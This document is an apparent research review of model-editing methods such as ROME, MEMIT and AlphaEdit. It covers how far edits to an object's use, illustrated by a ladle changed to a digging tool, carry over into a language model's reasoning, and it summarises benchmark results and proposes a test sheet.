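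Reddy and Kuo (2025), in *CaseEdit*, tested this editor on household objects, which makes their study the closest published test of editing uses. Their dataset has 900 edits. In one, a butter knife changes from a tool for spreading to one for tightening flathead screws. GPT-4o-mini wrote the new facts by first proposing an unusual place for the object, in this case a garage toolbox. After 50 edits in a row, the models answered multiple-choice questions with five options, including the old fact and the new one:

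| Editor | Edited fact | Reworded or reversed question | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| MEMIT | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| MEMIT_CSK | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The scores suggest that ordinary editors can change everyday facts about objects, but the evidence has several weaknesses. The scores cover uses, properties and locations together. The questions test whether the model can pick out the new use, not whether it would produce it unprompted. MEMIT_CSK ran on the older GPT-2 XL, and the paper gives the other editors' base model as LLaMA 3.2 3B in one place and LLaMA 3 8B in another. The unedited model also scored 0.00 on questions about other objects, but it should have scored perfectly if the measure captured whether answers stayed the same.

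After a single AlphaEdit edit, most of the probability moved to the new fact, but the old one often kept some. Confidence in the new fact gradually declined as Reddy and Kuo made up to 200 further edits. Leaving some probability on "spreading" is a flaw if the edit was meant to replace the old use, but desirable if it was meant to add a new one.

Standard tests may also overstate how well edits work. Many of them use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct earlier words of an answer while scoring the later ones. If the answer is "digging soil", the test supplies "digging" and gives the model credit for producing "soil" next, even if the model would have begun with "serving" on its own. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared standard scores with those from a more realistic evaluation, making each edit separately in a fresh copy of Llama-2-7B-chat. On QAEdit, a set of question-answering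 edits, ROME's success rate fell from 95.5% to 58.5%, and MEMIT's from 92.9% to 55.2%. On CounterFact, the rates fell less, to 83.6% and 79.7%.

The fine-tuning method FT-M did slightly better than ROME in the realistic tests on both datasets, scoring 61.1% on QAEdit and 86.7% on CounterFact. On reworded questions, it scored higher than ROME on QAEdit (56.0% against 41.1%) and about the same on CounterFact. Locate-then-edit methods therefore have no clear advantage for single encyclopedic edits under these conditions. Many answers about an object's use are phrases, so an experiment on uses should let the edited model write out its own answer and compare the result with that of a fine-tuned model tested the same way.

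## Testing whether an edited use carries over into reasoning

An edited model that completes "A ladle is used for" with "digging soil" may have learned only that sentence. If the model uses the new fact in its reasoning, its answers to other questions should change too, such as what to bring when planting a tree. An edit propagates when it also changes the conclusions that follow from the edited fact.

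### What should follow from the new use

Someone who believed that ladles were for digging soil would bring one to plant a tree and suggest one when no spade was available. They would also infer that a ladle must be rigid, since a soft one would bend in the ground.

These consequences need careful wording to work as tests. Ladles are already rigid, so an unedited model would answer the last one correctly. A better question is whether a soft rubber ladle would do a ladle's usual job, because the answer is yes for soup and no for soil. The missing spade test has a similar problem, since an unedited model choosing between a ladle, a whisk and a napkin may pick the ladle because its bowl can hold soil.

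Other answers should stay the same. Whisks still beat eggs, spades still dig, and a ladle can still be made of metal.

Some consequences of editing a ladle's use to digging are open to dispute because the edit conflicts with the ladle's shape. A round bowl on a long, thin handle suits a soup pot but makes a poor spade. After the edit, a model might describe ladles as having flat blades, or it might keep the bowl and describe them as bad digging tools. Neither answer is clearly wrong, nor is it clear whether the model should now place ladles in the shed instead of the kitchen. Consequences are easier to score when the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, since everyone would agree that the tower is then in Italy. For edited uses, researchers can ask people to imagine the new fact, then score the model only on the consequences most of them agree on.

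### A probe set for commonsense edits

Gupta and colleagues built a probe set to test how far their corrections to true/false judgements spread. They took statements that both of their fine-tuned GPT-2 models had misjudged, 265 from PEP3k and 381 from 20Q, and used GPT-3 to write variations. For "Soil absorbs oil", which is true, the variations include:

- neighbours whose verdict should not change, such as "Rocks absorb oil" and "Soil absorbs fire"
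- neighbours whose verdict should change, such as "Dirt absorbs oil" and "Soil absorbs grease"
- paraphrases, such as "Ground takes in oil"
- a two-step explanation, which says that oil is a liquid that spreads and that soil is porous and can absorb it.

The table gives GPT-2 XL's results as percentages. "Kept" is the share of neighbours whose verdict stayed the same when it should have.

| Method | PEP3k kept | PEP3k paraphrases | PEP3k reasoning | 20Q kept | 20Q paraphrases | 20Q reasoning |
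|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100 | 33.64 | 31.13 | 100 | 33.70 | 39.38 |
| Edit at subject | 72.68 | 47.92 | 35.85 | 79.11 | 51.75 | 37.93 |
| Edit at verb | 58.15 | 37.41 | 31.13 | 86.69 | 35.91 | 37.80 |
| Edit at final noun | 57.96 | 43.99 | 34.72 | 84.25 | 47.87 | 41.90 |
| Fine-tuning, early stopping | 77.09 | 39.91 | 55.66 | 86.95 | 38.27 | 35.41 |
| Fine-tuning, fixed length | 25.89 | 68.70 | 62.26 | 38.37 | 60.20 | 40.72 |

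The edits improved the paraphrase scores but barely affected reasoning. On PEP3k, no edit raised the reasoning score by more than 4.7 points over the uncorrected model's, or about 25 of the 530 explanatory statements. Editing at the verb corrected the most PEP3k statements (87.92%) but did not change the reasoning score. On 20Q, two of the three edits lowered the reasoning score slightly.

Fine-tuning with early stopping raised the reasoning score on PEP3k by 24.5 points, although it corrected only 39.63% of the original statements. It lowered the reasoning score on 20Q. Fine-tuning for a fixed length gave the best paraphrase scores on both datasets and the best reasoning score on PEP3k, but it changed about three quarters of the PEP3k verdicts that should have stayed the same.

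Gupta and colleagues conclude that their method performs well across the metrics, while fine-tuning sacrifices performance on either the affected statements or the unaffected ones. The edits do balance the two better than fixed-length fine-tuning. But the conclusion overstates how well the edits carry over into reasoning. For every edit to GPT-2 XL, the average over all the statements that should have changed stayed below 50%, partly because the probe set contains only statements that had been hard for the models.

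A more favourable result came from the smaller GPT-2 Large, where editing at the final noun raised the PEP3k reasoning score from 32.08% to 46.04%. However, after this edit the model kept its verdict on only 44.15% of the neighbouring statements with a different subject, so the gain may come from a general shift in its judgements.

### What the reasoning score measures

The reasoning score is the share of explanatory statements that the model labels "True". All of these statements are supposed to be true, so a model that labeled everything "True" would score 100%. The gains from fine-tuning could therefore arise because the model outputs "True" more often in general. To detect this, the probe set would need a false counterpart for each explanation, such as "Soil is waterproof".

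The statements are also reasons for the edited fact rather than conclusions from it. For example, soil absorbs oil partly because it is porous, and a model could have known about this porosity before the edit. A new conclusion would be that oil spilled on soil sinks in instead of forming a puddle. A score on these statements, whether low or high, is therefore only weak evidence about whether edits propagate.

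This format would not work for the ladle edit. The claim that ladles are good for digging is false, so any explanation of it would have to be false too. Few of the published items concern uses. "Sunglasses block sun" comes close to describing one, and its explanation, that dark lenses reduce the light reaching the eyes, is a fair account of how sunglasses work.

### Ripple effects and multi-hop questions

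*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced six kinds of broader test for whether edits to encyclopedic facts propagate. It illustrates them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The right-hand column adapts each test to the ladle.

| Test | Example for Prince | Equivalent for the ladle |
|---|---|---|
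| Logical consequence | The new sibling's sibling is Prince | Ladles are among the things people dig with |
| Fact about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | Where people find the material that ladles move |
| Fact reached through another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | The use of the utensil that an Italian calls a "mestolo" |
| Other name for the subject | Siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | The use of a soup ladle |
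| Other answers stay | Tyka Nelson is still a sibling | Ladles still pour batter, if the edit only adds a use |
| Other relations stay | Prince's mother | The ladle's material |

The benchmark covers 54 relations from Wikidata. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, the average score across the six tests was between 38% and 66% for methods that edit weights. In GPT-2, ROME scored 26.5% on logical consequences and about 38% on each of the two tests that combine facts. Scores were at least 86.8% throughout when questions used another name for the edited subject.

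Edits to well-known subjects were harder to propagate. ROME's score on logical consequences in GPT-J was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more related facts that need to change. Models also know many facts about common household objects, so edits to those objects may behave like edits to popular subjects.

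In 200 cases where LLaMA failed to answer a related question correctly after a ROME edit, it gave the original answer in only 20.5%, declined to answer in 45%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%. A study of ladles should therefore include some open-ended questions, because a multiple-choice test would hide the refusals and unrelated answers.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether edits carry through chains of two to four facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. The table shows the results for GPT-J in percentages. MEND is an editor that trains a separate network to turn gradients into weight changes.

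| Method | Edited facts recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Multi-hop questions | With reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After editing with MEMIT, GPT-J could recall every fact in 91.3% of the chains but correctly answered only 7.0% of the questions about them, even though a correct answer to any of three wordings counted. MEMIT scored 0.3% on edits based on real changes in the world.

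Editing explains at most part of the failure. Zhong and colleagues selected chains in which the unedited model could recall every fact, but it still answered only 40.5% of the questions. A cleaner measure of propagation would use only question types that the model could answer before the edit.

*DeepEdit* (2024) found that 998 of the 3,000 items in the benchmark's standard subset had answers that edits from other items contradicted. This is a problem when researchers apply or store all the edits together. Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset in September 2024. The same problem could easily arise with edits to tool uses. If one edit makes ladles the tool for digging and another makes whisks the tool for digging, the right choice for planting a tree is unclear.

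Much of the newer work still uses old models. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) tests GPT-J, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) also uses GPT-J. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's edits propagated better in larger models, so these scores may underestimate how well edits would propagate in current ones.

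### Changing a category to change its properties

Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, studied what happens to a thing's properties when an edit changes its category. If a Siamese becomes a kind of dog, it should bark. The benchmark has 976 edits to animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments, with multiple-choice questions about each new category's properties. The edit itself never mentions the properties. The scores are percentages for Llama-2 7B, where guessing gives about 25% on the property questions:

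| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | Category stated in prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the new category | 3 | 98 | 78 | 100 | – |
| Properties that should change | 14 | 23 | 43 | 47 | 86 |
| Properties that should stay | 78 | 73 | 76 | 91 | 91 |

ROME changed many properties that were not specified in the edit, so its edits partly propagated. Fine-tuning almost always changed the category but did no better than guessing on the properties. The unedited model scored below chance because the options included the original property, which it tended to choose. Its score is therefore a better baseline than 25% for a question with four options.

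The answers from the 19 human participants show that people largely agree about such consequences when the questions are simple. The edits made agreement easier, since anyone who knows what a dog is can say what a Siamese would do if it were a dog. People can infer much less about the ladle's shape or location from its new use.

A few of the properties resemble uses. For example, cows are "kept for their milk", and dogs and cats are kept as pets. These properties concern animals rather than tools, and Powell and colleagues do not score them separately. Their method could still directly test whether models infer uses from categories. A researcher could edit a model to classify a ladle as a garden tool, without mentioning any use, and then ask it what people do with a ladle. If the model answered "digging" or "planting", it would be deriving the use at least partly from the category.

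Reddy and Kuo's household edits would also work well for such a test. For example, a researcher could change only what the butter knife is for and then ask the model whether people keep it in a toolbox. The high scores Reddy and Kuo report are for questions about the edited fact itself, not for inferences like this one.

In *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs*, which tests edits to long commonsense answers, the generalization score for GPT-J rose from 12.1 without editing to 21.8 with MEMIT and 57.4 with DEM. This score measures whether an edit carries over to reworded prompts, which is necessary for reasoning with it but doesn't require the model to draw a new conclusion.

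### Why an edit may not carry over

One explanation is that the later steps of reasoning happen in a part of the model that the edit does not reach. To answer what people usually wash off a ladle, the edited model has to get from the ladle to digging, and then from digging to soil. *CaKE* (2025) places the second step at the last token of the prompt. The vector that ROME writes at "ladle" only has to make the model output "digging", so it may lack what later layers need to get from digging to soil.

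The problem is worse when the question does not name the ladle. To answer "What do people use a mestolo for?", the model has to translate the word before it can look up the use. If it arrives at "ladle" only in the upper layers at the end of the prompt, the computation has already passed the edited layers. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* separates 240 questions in which the edited fact comes first from 359 in which it comes second. It also tests repeating an edit in different layers.

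If this explanation is right, letting the model write out its reasoning should help. Once the word "ladle" is in the text, the model processes it from the first layer again and the edit can take effect. The evidence from MQuAKE is mixed. Writing out the steps raised ROME's score from 7.4% to 19.9% and slightly lowered the unedited model's, which fits the explanation. But MEMIT gained only 4.8 points, and on the real-world changes the unedited model gained as much as ROME did. *CaKE* adds further support. It trains models on tasks that require using the new fact, and reports better results on MQuAKE than existing editors.

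A second explanation applies particularly to uses. The model may infer a ladle's use from its shape and category, which the edit leaves unchanged. A question about planting trees may then lead it to infer the old use again. No published experiment has tested this explanation. If it is right, new uses should carry over into reasoning better for objects whose appearance reveals little about their use, such as microwaves, than for ladles and scissors.

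The edit may also work only for particular wordings. In the probe set of Gupta and colleagues, edits at the subject worked poorly when a synonym replaced the subject. On PEP3k, the model judged 27.75% of statements correctly when the subject was replaced, such as "soil" with "dirt", compared with 56.83% when the verb was replaced and 58.67% when the final noun was. Edits at the verb or final noun also worked poorly when a synonym replaced the edited word. This suggests that the edits depend more on particular words than on their meanings.

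Wei and colleagues found a similar limit when they changed which part of an encyclopedic fact the model had to supply. In one example, an edit changes Lyon's twin city from Beirut to Manila. When the prompt left out the answer, ROME gave the new answer in GPT-J an average lead of 99.5 percentage points over the old one. When the prompt named both places and left out the relation, the lead was only 0.13 points. The second figure is hard to interpret because a relation can be phrased in many ways, each with a low probability. The reverse experiment is more convincing. An edit made through the relation prompt worked almost perfectly on that prompt, but the old city still led by 3.8 points when the model had to name the twin.

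Reversed questions fail for the simpler reason that the edited word isn't in the prompt. In *TAXI*, ROME's success at changing the category fell from 78% to 10% when the question gave the category and asked for the animal. An edit at "ladle" likewise cannot influence the first word after "To plant a tree, people use a", so a fair test has to include the ladle among the options in the prompt.

After an edit, a model's answers may change in ways that look like reasoning but are not. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations between a model's internal representations, which need not match how people relate the facts. Such correlations could spread an edit about ladles to scoops. They could also produce a correct answer about planting trees if the edit simply made "digging" and "garden" more likely everywhere.

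### Putting the new fact in the prompt

Researchers can also leave the weights unchanged and begin the prompt with "Imagine that a ladle was used for digging soil". Comparing the results with those from the edited model helps separate a failed edit from a failure of reasoning. If the model draws the right conclusion from the prompt but not from the edit, the edit has not carried over into its reasoning. If it fails in both cases, it may be unable to draw the conclusion, or the conclusion may be one that people would also dispute.

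Cohen and colleagues found that, on average, the prompt outscored ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX and by 29 points in LLaMA. For edits to popular entities in LLaMA, the prompt scored 57.2% on logical consequences, compared with 22.0% for ROME. On relations that should stay the same, it scored 78.0%, compared with 20.6% for ROME.

In *TAXI*, the prompt scored 47% on properties that should change, barely better than ROME's 43%. People given the same instruction scored 86%. Most of the shortfall in that experiment therefore comes from how Llama-2 7B reasons about an imagined category, and a better editor would not necessarily fix it. The difference between the two studies is a good reason to run the prompt version of every ladle question instead of assuming a ceiling of 100%.

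A prompt can also help a model answer correctly without reasoning. On *TAXI*'s reversed questions, the prompted model scored 100%, better than people did on the easier forward questions. Powell and colleagues suspect that it was just favouring a word it had recently seen. A suitable control would tell the model that a whisk is used for digging soil, mention a ladle in passing, and then ask which of the two to take to plant a tree. Choosing the ladle would suggest that the model had not used the link between the tool and its use.

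Zhong and colleagues kept all the edited facts in a searchable memory outside the model. Their method, MeLLo, splits a question into steps and checks each tentative answer against the most relevant stored fact. With GPT-J it answered 38.9% of the multi-hop questions, about twice the best score from editing the weights. The score fell to 14.2% when the memory held the edits for all 3,000 items. MeLLo's advantage comes partly from splitting the question, so its scores do not measure the effect of the prompt alone.

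### A test sheet for the ladle

The sheet below tests an edit that changes an object's use from serving soup to digging soil. The "before" answers are predictions, which researchers should check on the unedited model.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do people do with ladles? (free answer) | Serve soup | Dig soil | Near 0% |
| Which would you take to plant a tree: a ladle, a rake, a sieve or a hose? | Rake | Ladle | 25% |
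| There is no spade. Which would you dig with: a ladle, a rake, a dustpan or a watering can? | Uncertain | Ladle | 25% |
| True or false: a soft rubber ladle would do its usual job well. A soft rubber ladle would do its usual job badly. | True, false | False, true | 25% for both |
| What do people usually wash off a ladle: soup, soil, paint or flour? | Soup | Soil | 25% |
| What is a mestolo for: serving soup, digging soil, sweeping or cutting? | Serving soup | Digging soil | 25% |
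| What is a whisk for: beating eggs, digging soil, sweeping or cutting? | Beating eggs | Beating eggs | 25% |
| What is a ladle usually made of: metal, paper, wool or soil? | Metal | Metal | 25% |
| What shape is a ladle, and where do people keep it? (free answer) | Bowl with a handle, kitchen | Disputable, so not scored | – |

The paired statements address the flaw in the earlier reasoning score, because a model that always answers "True" gets only one of the two right and earns no credit. The mestolo question is useful only if the model can translate "mestolo" as "ladle". To check this, the researcher can have the model write out its steps and count the answer only if "ladle" appears among them. This follows the hop-wise accuracy measure in *PokeMQA* (2023), which checks the intermediate answers as well as the final one.

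The scoring rule can change the chance level. If each question had three wordings and a correct answer to any one of them counted, as in MQuAKE, random guessing among four options would succeed 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³) instead of 25%. Reporting the share of individual questions answered correctly, counting each wording separately, is safer. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* reports this alongside the score per case.

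Researchers should give the sheet to five versions of the model:

1. the unedited model
2. the model with the ladle edit
3. a model whose edit makes ladles the tool for sweeping floors, to show how much any edit to the ladle disturbs the answers
4. a model whose edit makes whisks the tool for digging soil, to show whether the edit has merely made digging more likely in general
5. the unedited model with the new use stated in the prompt.

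One object is too few to support a conclusion, so the sheet needs versions for many tools, along with matched edits to encyclopedic facts. With 100 tools and four answer options, guessing would usually give a score between about 17% and 33%.

In a hypothetical test of 100 tools, the unedited model chooses the edited tool in 40% of the missing-spade questions. The score is 42% after the unrelated edit to the same tool, 54% after the edit under test, and 80% with the new use in the prompt. The edit under test adds 12 points beyond the effect of editing in general, and the prompt adds 40 points, so the edit's gain is 30% of the prompt's. Comparing 54% with a chance level of 25% would make the edit look far more successful, because the unedited model already chooses many of these tools for their shape.
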